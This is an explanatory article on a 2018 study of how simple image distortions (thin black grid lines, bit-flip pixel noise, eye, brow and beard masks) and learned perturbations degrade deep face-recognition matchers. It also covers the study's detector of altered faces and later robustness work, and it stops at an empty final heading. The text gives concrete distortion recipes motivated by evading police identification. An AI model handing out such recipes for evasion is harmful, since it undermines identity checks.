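# The 2018 study by Goswami, Ratha, Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa on how altered images defeat deep face recognition

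## The paper and how face matching is measured

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. By the middle of the 2010s the best software for it relied on deep neural networks, which learn from many example faces what to measure in a photograph. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) claimed that simple alterations to a photograph, such as a few thin black lines or a dark band across the eyes, badly lower the accuracy of such software. They also claimed that these alterations can be detected from the numbers a network produces in its inner layers, and that switching off the parts of the network the alterations disturb most restores some of the lost accuracy.

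Gaurav Goswami worked at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university in the Indian capital, and at IBM's laboratory in Bangalore. Akshay Agarwal, Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa were also at IIIT-Delhi, and Nalini Ratha was at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in the United States. They presented the work at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in New Orleans from 2 to 7 February 2018, and the paper is on pages 6829 to 6836 of the proceedings. Two weeks after the conference, the *International Journal of Computer Vision* received a manuscript by the same five people that was three times as long. The journal published it online on 22 March 2019 as *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019). This version adds a third collection of photographs, more kinds of attack, and settings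 missing from the conference paper.

Governments use face recognition for passports, visas and police work, and the researchers considered successful attacks there unacceptable. In the journal version they described two kinds of attacker, one who wants to hide from the police and one who wants to gain entry as somebody else. They also considered unintentional changes, such as the lamination on an old passport photograph or a newly grown beard. They were therefore interested in alterations that require no knowledge of the network.

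### From a photograph to a score

A digital photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, three by three in the widely used network VGG-Face. The program slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. Each later layer applies its own filters to the results of the layer before it, so later filters pick out larger and more complicated patterns. Near the end, the network condenses the results into a fixed-length list of numbers called the descriptor. According to Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel's *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016), VGG-Face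 turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 4,096 numbers, and Lightened CNN, an early version of the LightCNN that Goswami and colleagues tested, turns a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels into 512.

Developers usually train such a network to name the people in its training photographs, but a verification system has to handle people who weren't in them. Engineers therefore remove the last layer, which names people, and use the list of numbers produced by the layer before it, as Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) explain in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*.

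The system then compares the two lists. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition Against Image Degradations* (Grm, Štruc and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method. If f(x) is the descriptor of image x, the system computes the cosine similarity of f(x₁) and f(x₂) by multiplying the lists element by element, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of each list. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared elements. For example, the descriptors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and two lists that point in exactly the same direction score 1. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold T.

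Altering a photograph disrupts face matching by changing the photograph's descriptor. *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a single face. Two photographs of the same person scored 0.79 with VGG-Face. As the researchers added increasing random noise to one of them, the score fell to 0.62, 0.43 and then 0.22. A person could still easily recognize the face in the noisiest version.

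### Genuine accepts and false accepts

Whether 0.43 counts as a match depends on the chosen value of T. Two rates describe the effects of that choice. The genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts as a match. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts.

Take an invented test with 10 same-person pairs, which score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.39 and 0.30, and 100 different-person pairs, of which the top three score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.49 and all the others fall below 0.45. Moving the threshold gives:

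| Threshold | Same-person pairs accepted | GAR | Different-person pairs accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 100 | 0% |

A GAR means little on its own, since anyone can raise it by lowering the threshold. Researchers therefore fix the FAR and report the GAR at that rate. Goswami and colleagues fixed the FAR at 1%.

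Allowing 1% of casual impersonation attempts to succeed is lenient. Rozsa and colleagues allowed 0.1%, or one in 1,000, because they wanted something like a system in real use. *The Challenge of Face Recognition from Digital Point-and-Shoot Cameras* (Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues, 2013) introduced one of the two photograph collections used in the 2018 study. It relaxed the customary 0.1% to 1% because the photographs were so hard to match.

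GAR at a fixed FAR measures only how much the same-person and different-person scores overlap. Suppose an alteration lowers every score in the invented test by 0.15. With the threshold left at 0.60, only three of the ten same-person pairs pass, and the GAR drops from 50% to 30%. But the highest different-person score is now 0.47, so a threshold of 0.45 gives a FAR of 1% again and returns the GAR to 50%. Goswami and colleagues computed a new table of scores for every alteration and reported GAR at 1% FAR each time, which implies that they also reset the threshold each time. An operator who kept a threshold set on clean photographs would get different results, quite possibly worse ones.

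GAR is also a better measure of success for somebody hiding from the police than for somebody posing as another person. A falling GAR means that the system more often fails to match two pictures of the same person. It does not directly measure how often an altered photograph passes as a particular other person.

### What researchers knew by 2017

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a trained model get it wrong. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest alteration that would change its answer. For every network and image they tried, they found one that a person could hardly see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on none of the same images.

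Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple reason why small changes to an image can fool a network. Much of what a network computes is weighted sums, and a colour image of the size that VGG-Face takes contains 150,528 numbers. If each number is shifted by an amount too small to notice, always in the direction that increases the sum, the shifts add up to a large change at the output. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. The argument doesn't depend on the network being deep, and the three researchers pointed out that plain linear classifiers "have the same problem".

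In October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues presented *Accessorize to a Crime*, which showed that people wearing specially printed eyeglass frames could evade face recognition systems built on VGG-Face or pass as someone else. The attack worked in front of a real camera, without altering the digital image.

Goswami and colleagues cited all three of these works and used the word "attack" for two different things. One is the learned perturbation, a faint change computed from a network's own mathematics, an approach that began with Szegedy and colleagues. The other is the distortion, a visible alteration that Goswami's team designed by hand without reference to any network. The distortions were the team's main contribution to attack methods.

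They also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the "first reported research on finding singularities" in deep face recognition "along with detection and mitigation of such attacks". "Singularities" here means inputs on which the network fails, and has no mathematical sense.

Others had shown before Goswami and colleagues that altered images can defeat deep face recognition. Besides the work on eyeglass frames, Rozsa and colleagues showed in November 2016 that faint computed changes could make VGG-Face descriptors of one person resemble those of another, and that systems which compare descriptors were easier to fool this way than the complete network, which includes a layer that names the person. Earlier work on visible alterations was even more similar. In 2016 Karahan and colleagues tested VGG-Face and two other networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection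 of web photographs of well-known people. The networks had to pick the right person out of a gallery of 4,249. VGG-Face did so for 70.13% of the clean photographs, but only 6.33% with a black rectangle over the eyes and brows, 20.70% with the nose blacked out, and 41.50% with everything below the nose blacked out. These masks closely resemble the ones that Goswami and colleagues drew two years later. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel tested real accessories, using an existing collection of photographs of 126 people, 110 of whom had all the pictures the test needed. From a plain reference photograph, VGG-Face identified about 86% of them in a scarf and about 34% in sunglasses. Grm and colleagues ran a similar study on verification, with noise, blur, brightness and missing regions, but it appeared only in October 2017 and was more a contemporary than a predecessor.

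None of these degradation studies is in the conference paper's list of references, and neither is the work of Rozsa and colleagues.

The words "along with detection and mitigation" give the claim to be first more support. Karahan and colleagues only recommended training networks on degraded images. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel repaired one kind of damage. On the most harshly lit faces they tested, correcting the lighting before matching raised VGG-Face's accuracy from 13.85% to 73.82%, but they did not try to detect which images needed correction. Methods for detecting adversarial examples existed by 2017, and Goswami and colleagues listed half a dozen, mostly built for general image classifiers. A narrower claim therefore seems fair, that Goswami and colleagues were early, and perhaps first, to measure, detect and repair deliberate alterations within one study of face recognition. They may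 have come to a similar view, since the introduction to the journal version omits the sentence about being first and its survey of earlier work includes Rozsa and colleagues.

In their abstract, Goswami and colleagues describe their distortions as inspired by ones that older, "shallow" methods handle well. That claim deserves some caution, because Karahan and colleagues had already pointed to two studies in which poor contrast, brightness or focus significantly hurt a commercial face matcher and a shallow one. To test whether deep networks are more fragile, Goswami and colleagues needed a matcher of the older type for comparison.

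### The five matchers

The authors compared four deep systems with one conventional product, and adjusted none of them to the test photographs.

OpenFace is a free reimplementation of FaceNet, a 2015 network trained to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. VGG-Face, the large network already described, was trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 people. LightCNN is much smaller, with five convolutional layers (layers of sliding filters), and its training data covered 99,891 people. L-CSSE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it, with an added penalty in training that helps it tell people apart. Singh and Vatsa, two of the study's authors, had published L-CSSE with Angshul Majumdar in 2017.

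The fifth is an unnamed commercial matcher. In the journal version, the authors could say only that it does not use deep learning. It is the only conventional matcher compared with the deep ones, and it was not a strong one. On undistorted photographs from the point-and-shoot collection, it reached a GAR of 40.3% at 1% FAR. Beveridge and colleagues had obtained 55% in 2013 with a commercial product called PittPatt, at the same FAR, on the frontal photographs of that collection. On the police photographs in the other collection, the unnamed matcher reached 24.1%. Beveridge and colleagues cite a 2010 evaluation with a rate of 99.7% at the stricter FAR of 0.1%, on different frontal photographs from mugshot-like settings. A matcher that starts at 24.1% has few percentage points to lose, so a small drop is weak evidence that it withstands altered images.

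### The two photograph collections

Beveridge and colleagues assembled the Point and Shoot Challenge (PaSC) to show how badly face recognition coped with amateur snapshots. It holds 9,376 still images of 293 people, taken with five ordinary cameras at nine places indoors and outdoors. Many are blurred or badly lit. Comparisons between photographs from the same day are excluded because they are much easier to match. Goswami and colleagues used the frontal half, 4,688 images, split into two sets of 2,344, and compared every image in one set with every image in the other, which gives about 5.5 million scores. Only about 19,000 of these would be for same-person pairs if the frontal images divide evenly among the 293 people, as the design intended. A FAR of 1% would then mean roughly 55,000 wrong acceptances.

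Founds, Orlans and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)*, prepared the second collection for the FBI from the records of 518 people who had died. Most of it is frontal or nearly frontal photographs with a date of arrest attached. Of its 1,309 images, 858 show the face within 15 degrees of straight on, and Goswami and colleagues compared each of these with every other. MEDS-II is closer than PaSC to the police uses that worried them, and its images are generally of better quality. However, each GAR on MEDS-II rests on a small fraction of the same-person comparisons that PaSC provides. Founds and colleagues counted 2,208 same-person pairs among the 1,219 frontal and near-frontal images, and the 858 strictly frontal images must contain fewer. About half the people contributed only one image, which cannot form a same-person pair.

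## Five image distortions and how far they lowered accuracy

Two of the five distortions that Goswami and colleagues designed, black lines and pixel noise, can be applied to any image. The other three are masks that cover part of a face, so the researchers first used Dlib, a free software library, to locate the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

### How the distortions work

To draw the grid lines, the program picks random points along the top and left edges of the image. It joins each top point to one on the bottom edge and each left point to one on the right edge, then sets every pixel along these one-pixel-wide lines to 0 (black). In the journal version, Goswami and colleagues used 4 to 10 lines per image. Ten lines cover at most about 4.5% of an image at VGG-Face's input size.

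The pixel noise changes a pixel's brightness, which a computer stores as a number from 0 to 255 written in eight binary digits, or bits. The first bit is worth 128, the second 64, the third 32, and so on down to 1. The program flips one of the first three bits, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. For example, a mid-grey pixel might have a brightness of 150, or 10010110 in binary. Flipping the first bit subtracts 128 and leaves 22, which is nearly black. Flipping the second adds 64 and gives 214, and flipping the third adds 32 and gives 182.

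The program flips the first bit in 3% of the pixels, the second in 5% and the third in 10%, choosing pixels at random for each bit. Some pixels are chosen more than once, so about 17% of the image's pixels change. Flipping the last bit, which changes a pixel's brightness by only 1, did not affect the deep networks. Flipping only one bit lowered accuracy little, and flipping all of the first three lowered it the most.

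The eye mask is a black band across the full width of the image. The program blackens every pixel whose height is between y − d/ψ and y + d/ψ, where y is the average height of the two eye centres, d is the horizontal distance between them, and ψ is a number that sets the thickness of the band. If the eyes are 60 pixels apart and ψ is 4, the band extends 15 pixels above and below y. A larger face gets a thicker band. The brow mask covers the forehead and eyebrows. The beard mask covers roughly the area where a full beard would grow, which the program works out from the outline of the face, the nose and the mouth.

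### What happened to the five matchers

For each distortion, Goswami and colleagues randomly picked half of the images in a collection, altered them, and compared all the pairs again. About a quarter of the pairs therefore contained no altered image, half contained one, and a quarter contained two. The table gives the GAR at 1% FAR, in percent.

| Collection | Matcher | Clean | Grid lines | Bit noise | Brow mask | Eye mask | Beard mask |
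|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSC | Commercial | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| PaSC | OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| PaSC | VGG-Face | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| PaSC | LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
| PaSC | L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| MEDS-II | Commercial | 24.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
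| MEDS-II | OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 16.4 | 48.2 |
| MEDS-II | VGG-Face | 78.4 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 47.7 |
| MEDS-II | LightCNN | 89.3 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 26.7 | 70.7 |
| MEDS-II | L-CSSE | 89.1 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 |

On the PaSC snapshots, a few thin lines cut VGG-Face's accuracy from 54.3% to 3.2% and OpenFace's from 39.4% to 10.1%. L-CSSE fell much less, from 61.2% to 43.1%, and the commercial matcher fell from 40.3% to 24.3%. Lines and noise lowered accuracy less on MEDS-II, which has better photographs, and VGG-Face still accepted about half of the same-person pairs there.

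The eye mask was the most damaging distortion on MEDS-II for every matcher, and it reduced the commercial matcher's accuracy to zero on both collections. This matches the 2016 results of Karahan and colleagues, and newer matchers still have the problem. *Printed and Scanned* (2026), a study of manipulated passport-style photographs, cites evidence that dark sunglasses harm identification about as much as severe blur does.

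In the journal version, Goswami and colleagues added a third collection, from the Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge, with 34,729 photographs of 570 people. Accuracy fell less on this collection than on the other two. On its higher-quality files, distortion lowered LightCNN's accuracy from 88.5% to 75.9% and VGG-Face's from 52.7% to 44.3%.

### Whether deep networks are more fragile

Goswami and colleagues concluded that deep systems lose more accuracy overall than the commercial matcher. For instance, grid lines on PaSC images lowered OpenFace's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points and the commercial matcher's by 16.0.

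The matchers started from different scores, so the percentage of its clean score that each one lost is also a useful measure. With grid lines on PaSC images, VGG-Face lost 94% of its score, OpenFace 74%, LightCNN 59%, the commercial matcher 40% and L-CSSE 30%. VGG-Face, OpenFace and LightCNN lost more than the commercial matcher in both points and percentage. L-CSSE lost slightly more points than the commercial matcher but a smaller percentage, and its score with grid lines was still higher than the commercial matcher's score on clean photographs. Goswami and colleagues thought L-CSSE was more resilient because it is an autoencoder, a design they said copes better with noise.

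On PaSC, the beard mask lowered the commercial matcher's score by 85%, while VGG-Face, the worst-affected deep system, lost 56%. Goswami and colleagues acknowledged that the deep systems handled covered faces better, and suggested that the small faces in PaSC gave the commercial matcher too little information.

Drops in percentage points are especially misleading on MEDS-II. Grid lines lowered the commercial matcher's score by 3.2 points and L-CSSE's by 7.2, but those drops are 13% and 8% of their clean scores. With grid lines, bit noise, or the brow or beard mask, every deep system still scored higher than the commercial matcher did on clean images. Anyone choosing among these five systems to match damaged police photographs would have had little reason to pick the commercial matcher.

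The results therefore support the narrower claim that OpenFace and VGG-Face were unusually sensitive to thin lines and noise. VGG-Face and L-CSSE are both deep networks, yet their results differ more from each other than L-CSSE's do from the commercial matcher's. One commercial product also can't represent shallow methods in general.

### Conflicting figures for VGG-Face

The clean scores for VGG-Face are uncertain. Goswami and colleagues wrote in the text of the conference paper that grid lines lowered VGG-Face's accuracy on PaSC by 28.1 points, but the scores in their table give a drop of 51.1 points. They also wrote that the deep systems scored 60 to 89% on clean MEDS-II photographs, but the lowest score in the table is 66.7%.

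The journal version contains two sets of scores on unaltered images. VGG-Face scores 31.2% on PaSC and 60.1% on MEDS-II where Goswami and colleagues list the effects of the distortions, but 54.3% and 78.4% where they report repairs and DeepFool. They do not explain the difference. The scores on distorted images are the same in both versions.

The choice of baseline hardly affects the conclusion on PaSC, where grid lines cut accuracy by 90% relative to the lower baseline and 94% relative to the higher one. It matters more on MEDS-II, where grid lines lowered accuracy by either 9.8 or 28.1 percentage points.

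### Did altered strangers start to look alike?

The 3.2% score is surprisingly low, given that half the test images were unaltered. About a quarter of the same-person pairs contained no altered image, so their similarity scores can't have changed. At a fixed threshold, VGG-Face would still accept 54.3% of those pairs, giving a GAR of about 13.6% even if it rejected every other same-person pair. With the lower baseline of 31.2%, the GAR would still be at least 7.8%.

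If the published figures and the description of the test are correct, the threshold must therefore have risen. With the FAR held at 1%, a higher threshold suggests that VGG-Face gave similar descriptors to altered photographs of different people, perhaps because it was responding more to the lines than to the faces. A small share of such pairs would be enough to raise the threshold. About a quarter of the different-person pairs contained two altered images, so if just 4% of these outscored all other different-person pairs, they would account for the full 1% of false accepts. The commercial matcher's zero under the eye mask also suggests that the threshold rose, since at a fixed threshold its accuracy on PaSC should still have been about 10%.

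This is an inference from the published scores, and Goswami and colleagues did not report thresholds that could confirm it. If it is right, an operator who kept the old threshold would have seen a GAR above 3.2% but also let in more impostors.

Later measurements show that such convergence can happen. In *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between descriptors, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. They used TopoFR, a recent matcher, on CPLFW, a difficult set of face pairs. Clean photographs of the same person were on average 0.560 apart, and those of different people 0.995. The strongest blur reduced the average distance between different people to 0.555, about the same as between clean photographs of one person. Frost, which covers parts of the image with white patches,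 reduced it only to 0.941.

Ordinary image damage more often causes missed matches than false ones. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested synthetic faces that were blurred, shrunk, turned, or given different brightness and contrast. The highest rate of missed matches was about 20 times the highest rate of false ones, though low contrast and excessive brightness could still produce many false matches. Whether damage leads a system to match different people seems to depend on the kind of damage and its severity, and can't be determined from the genuine accept rate (GAR) alone.

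### Comparison with learned perturbations

Goswami and colleagues also tested learned perturbations on VGG-Face, including DeepFool and universal perturbations. DeepFool repeatedly makes small changes to a photograph, moving it towards the point where the network's output would change. It stops once the output changes, which usually keeps the total change too faint to notice. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern meant to cause errors on almost any image. A program builds it by going through a set of images, finding a change that pushes each one towards a wrong output, and adding these changes together while limiting the strength of the total.

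DeepFool lowered VGG-Face's GAR on PaSC from 54.3% to 28.6%, but on MEDS-II the GAR rose slightly, from 78.4% to 78.8%. The size of the drop on PaSC depends on the threshold. The GAR fell less, from 84.8% to 79.8%, at the equal error rate, where the system wrongly rejects same-person pairs as often as it wrongly accepts different-person pairs.

Goswami and colleagues suspected that image quality explained the difference between the collections. They shrank the MEDS-II photographs by increasing amounts before altering them, then divided the GAR on altered images by the GAR on unaltered ones. The alterations lowered the GAR by a larger proportion as the images got smaller.

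In the conference paper, Goswami and colleagues described their simple distortions and learned perturbations as causing equivalent losses of accuracy. All five distortions lowered VGG-Face's accuracy on PaSC more than DeepFool did, but the learned perturbations were at a disadvantage because the researchers computed them on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, and then applied them to faces. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works on one particular image, so there is little reason to expect that change to work as well on another. The developers of FaceGuard, a later defence, found that perturbations aimed at the face matcher itself do far more harm.

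A perturbation designed to fool one matcher can fail on another. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) examines perturbations that people add to their own photographs to avoid recognition. MI-FGSM, a common method, had a protection score of 72.0 in the usual laboratory test but only 13.1 on the commercial service Face++. On three recent matchers, 90 to 98% of the protection measured in the laboratory disappeared when the images were prepared as they would be in a deployed system. Someone who can't inspect the matcher may therefore avoid recognition more successfully with a crude mask, if nobody looks at the photograph.

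### Corruption or attack

Goswami and colleagues defined adversarial attacks broadly enough to include a black band across the eyes. If a network D gives the answer l for an image I, an alteration a is a successful attack when D(a(I)) is anything other than l. The alteration doesn't have to be faint or found by searching for one that fools the network, so a raindrop on the lens could qualify.

Researchers now commonly separate attacks, which are optimised to cause errors, from corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), a paper on object recognition, for example, treats attacks as the worst case for security and corruptions as a possibly more realistic threat. Attacks can be plainly visible, like the printed eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues or the stickers and face masks in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition.

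In this usage, the five distortions are corruptions that somebody applies on purpose. The program places lines and noise at random and doesn't search for the most harmful arrangement. The GARs therefore reflect typical damage, and an attacker who could try many arrangements against the matcher might lower them considerably further. A border officer would notice most of these alterations at once, so they are a more serious threat to systems that process photographs without anyone looking at them.

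### How newer matchers cope

In *OODFace* (released in December 2024 and revised in 2025), Kang, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test. They tested 19 face recognition models and three commercial services under 30 conditions (20 corruptions and 10 changes in appearance, such as age, glasses and makeup), each at five levels of severity. They mainly measured accuracy on 6,000 image pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, where guessing would give 50%, so their figures aren't comparable with the GARs from 2018.

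Newer models handled partly covered faces well. When random blocks hid parts of the image, AdaFace, from 2022, fell only from 99.83% to 98.43%, averaged over the five levels, while FaceNet, the model OpenFace was based on, fell from 99.23% to 93.74%. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered accuracy much more. It turns scattered pixels black or white and is the distortion most similar to the bit noise. With it, AdaFace fell to 87.13%, and TopoFR, from 2024, fell from 99.78% to 70.70%. ShuffleNet, a small network, fell to 59.54%.

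A model's score on clean photographs poorly predicted how well it withstood corruption, which is consistent with the wide gap between VGG-Face and L-CSSE in the 2018 study. Kang and colleagues did not test grid lines or an older, shallow matcher, so their results can't show whether deep networks are more fragile than shallow ones.

Accuracy depends heavily on how severe the distortion is. With reduced contrast, Seo and colleagues measured 99.63% for TopoFR at the middle level and 66.60% at the strongest, again on Labeled Faces in the Wild. *FaceMoE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a matcher built for low-resolution faces, whose accuracy fell from 99.75% to 99.71% with slight blur and to 76.53% with heavy blur.

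The commercial services that Kang and colleagues tested often failed earlier, by finding no face in the picture. With random blocks, the services of Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent rejected 40%, 30% and 40% of the samples. Tencent's service was right on 98.77% of the samples with random blocks that it accepted. Aliyun's service rejected every sample with salt-and-pepper noise. Such rejections keep both impostors and rightful users from opening a locked door, but they help a person hiding from a police search.

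## Detecting altered faces from a network's layer responses

A system that can spot altered photographs can reject them or try to repair them before matching. Face detectors stop some of them, as they did in the commercial services that Kang and colleagues tested. But Goswami and colleagues found that about 60% of their distorted faces passed a standard face detector, so they looked for signs of alteration inside the matching network.

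Goswami and colleagues reasoned that if altering a photograph changes its descriptor, it must also change the responses of earlier layers. In the journal version, they showed how two VGG-Face layers responded to faces with grid lines or a beard mask. Many filters responded mainly to the alteration rather than the face.

### How the detector works

The first step is to find out what each layer normally produces. Goswami and colleagues took 50,248 frontal photographs from Multi-PIE, a collection of faces from Carnegie Mellon University, and picked 40,000 of them at random. They ran these through the network unaltered and averaged each layer's responses, element by element. If r(I) is a layer's response to image I, its average response m is:

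m = (r(I₁) + r(I₂) + … + r(I₄₀₀₀₀)) / 40,000

The second step measures how far a new photograph's response lies from that average, using the Canberra distance. With r₁, r₂ and so on for the elements of the new response, and m₁, m₂ and so on for those of the average, the distance is:

|r₁ − m₁| / (|r₁| + |m₁|) + |r₂ − m₂| / (|r₂| + |m₂|) + …

If a layer had only three elements, with a response of (2.2, 1.5, 0) and an average of (2, 0.5, 1), the first element would add 0.2/4.2, or about 0.05, to the distance. The second would add 1/2, or 0.5, and the third would add 1/1, or 1, for a total distance of about 1.55.

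No element can add more than 1 to the Canberra distance, so small elements count as much as large ones. A response of 0.022 against an average of 0.02 adds the same 0.05 as 2.2 against 2. An element that is zero for the new photograph adds the full 1, however small its average. Zeros are common in VGG-Face, which replaces negative results with zero, so the distance depends a good deal on which elements are zero. Goswami and colleagues also tried three better-known measures, including straight-line distance and cosine similarity. On MEDS-II, the Canberra distance gave at least 4.6% better accuracy than any of them.

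Each layer yields one distance, so VGG-Face gives 20 and LightCNN gives 13. In the last step, a support vector machine uses these distances to classify the face as clean or altered. It finds the boundary that separates the two groups of training examples with the widest possible gap, then classifies a new example by the side it falls on. The training examples were 10,000 clean Multi-PIE faces and 10,000 altered ones, 2,000 for each of the five distortions. A neural network used instead was 20 to 30% less accurate.

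### Accuracy on familiar distortions

Goswami and colleagues tested the detector on PaSC and MEDS-II photographs, half of them altered. Its training data had included the same distortions but not these people or cameras. For comparison, they trained two existing detectors on the same images. Adaptive noise reduction (Liang and colleagues, 2017) uses smoothing and coarser pixel values to expose added noise. Bayesian uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues, 2017) switches off random parts of a network and measures how uncertain its output is. The table gives accuracy in percent.

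| Collection | Distortion | Layer distances, VGG-Face | Layer distances, LightCNN | Adaptive noise reduction | Bayesian uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSC | Grid lines | 99.9 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| PaSC | Bit noise | 99.8 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| PaSC | Brow mask | 99.8 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| PaSC | Eye mask | 99.7 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| PaSC | Beard mask | 99.8 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
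| MEDS-II | Grid lines | 84.4 | 68.4 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| MEDS-II | Bit noise | 85.4 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| MEDS-II | Brow mask | 84.4 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| MEDS-II | Eye mask | 86.0 | 91.9 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| MEDS-II | Beard mask | 86.8 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 80.9 |

With VGG-Face, the detector was almost perfect on PaSC and scored 84.4 to 86.8% on MEDS-II. With LightCNN, it ranged from 68.4 to 93.2%. Both versions beat both rivals on every distortion, but the size of the lead is uncertain because Goswami and colleagues did not say which network the rivals ran on. It was probably LightCNN, since the rivals' scores rise and fall with LightCNN's, including its dip for grid lines on MEDS-II. On PaSC, the LightCNN version led the better rival by only 3 to 6 percentage points, while the VGG-Face version led by 12 to 22.

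Goswami and colleagues thought LightCNN's lower scores came from its smaller number of layers, which gives the support vector machine fewer distances to use. That can't be the whole explanation, because LightCNN did better than VGG-Face on four of the five distortions on MEDS-II. The number of distances also mattered less than one might expect. Using only the most informative VGG-Face distance, the detector averaged 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS-II, compared with 99.8% and 85.4% using all 20.

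Goswami and colleagues also trained the detector on learned perturbations. It outperformed both comparison methods by at least 11%, except on MEDS-II photographs altered with DeepFool, where the margin was just over 3%. DeepFool had not lowered VGG-Face's matching accuracy on MEDS-II, so missing those alterations would have done little harm.

### False alarms

Very bright or very dark lighting and exceptionally poor image quality made the detector flag clean photographs as altered. Goswami and colleagues partly attributed the lower accuracy on MEDS-II to lighting, which they said is extreme more often there than in PaSC. The detector measures distance from an average of clean Multi-PIE faces, and an unaltered but unusual photograph can be far from that average.

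In the journal version, Goswami and colleagues say they measured accuracy at the equal error rate, so 86% accuracy means the detector catches 86% of altered images and wrongly flags 14% of clean ones. If 10 out of 10,000 photographs were altered, the detector would catch about 9 and raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 160 would be genuine. At the 99.8% accuracy measured on PaSC, it would catch all 10 and raise about 20 false alarms.

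An operator could choose a stricter threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector would miss more alterations. Goswami and colleagues wrote that it still caught a high share of altered images at very low false alarm rates, though it did less well on masked PaSC faces with LightCNN. Finding the equal error rate requires knowing which test images are altered. In practice, an operator has to set the threshold beforehand and could get worse results.

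### Alterations missing from the training data

Attackers can choose an alteration that the detector's developers never thought of. For the journal version, Goswami and colleagues therefore ran a held-out attack test, training the detector on all but one kind of alteration and testing it on the remaining one. They treated their five distortions as one kind and added four learned perturbations: DeepFool, universal perturbations, the l2 attack and EAD. The l2 attack searches for an effective change while keeping its straight-line size small, and EAD is a variation that also limits the sum of the changes. The table gives accuracy in percent, with VGG-Face as the network.

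| Alteration left out of training | Layer distances, MEDS-II | Better rival, MEDS-II | Layer distances, PaSC | Better rival, PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 34.4 |
| Universal | 53.4 | 41.3 | 63.2 | 47.1 |
| l2 | 55.5 | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| EAD | 59.2 | 41.5 | 62.7 | 42.2 |
| The five distortions | 58.1 | 38.9 | 53.9 | 32.8 |

The detector scored between 50.6% and 63.6%, and guessing would score 50% if half the test images were altered, as in the earlier tests. On PaSC, its accuracy on the five distortions fell from nearly 100% to 53.9% when its training left them out. Training on a similar attack did not help much either. EAD is a variation of the l2 attack, but a detector trained on EAD and the other alterations scored only 55.5% against l2 on MEDS-II.

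Goswami and colleagues concluded that their method generalises better than its rivals to attacks absent from its training. It scored higher in every case, but both rivals always scored below 50%, which makes them a poor standard for comparison. If half the images were altered, reversing every answer of the rival that scored 32.8% would give 67.2%, well above the 53.9% for layer distances. Although nobody could have known in advance to reverse the answers, scores that low suggest that the rivals had learned a cue that was misleading in the test. Software that rates image quality had a similar problem when Goswami and colleagues used it to detect distortions. It tended to classify high-resolution altered photographs as clean and low-resolution clean ones as altered, and one of its scores was only 16.1%.

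At the end of the journal version, Goswami and colleagues acknowledged that their defence still had to become robust to unseen attacks.

### An independent test

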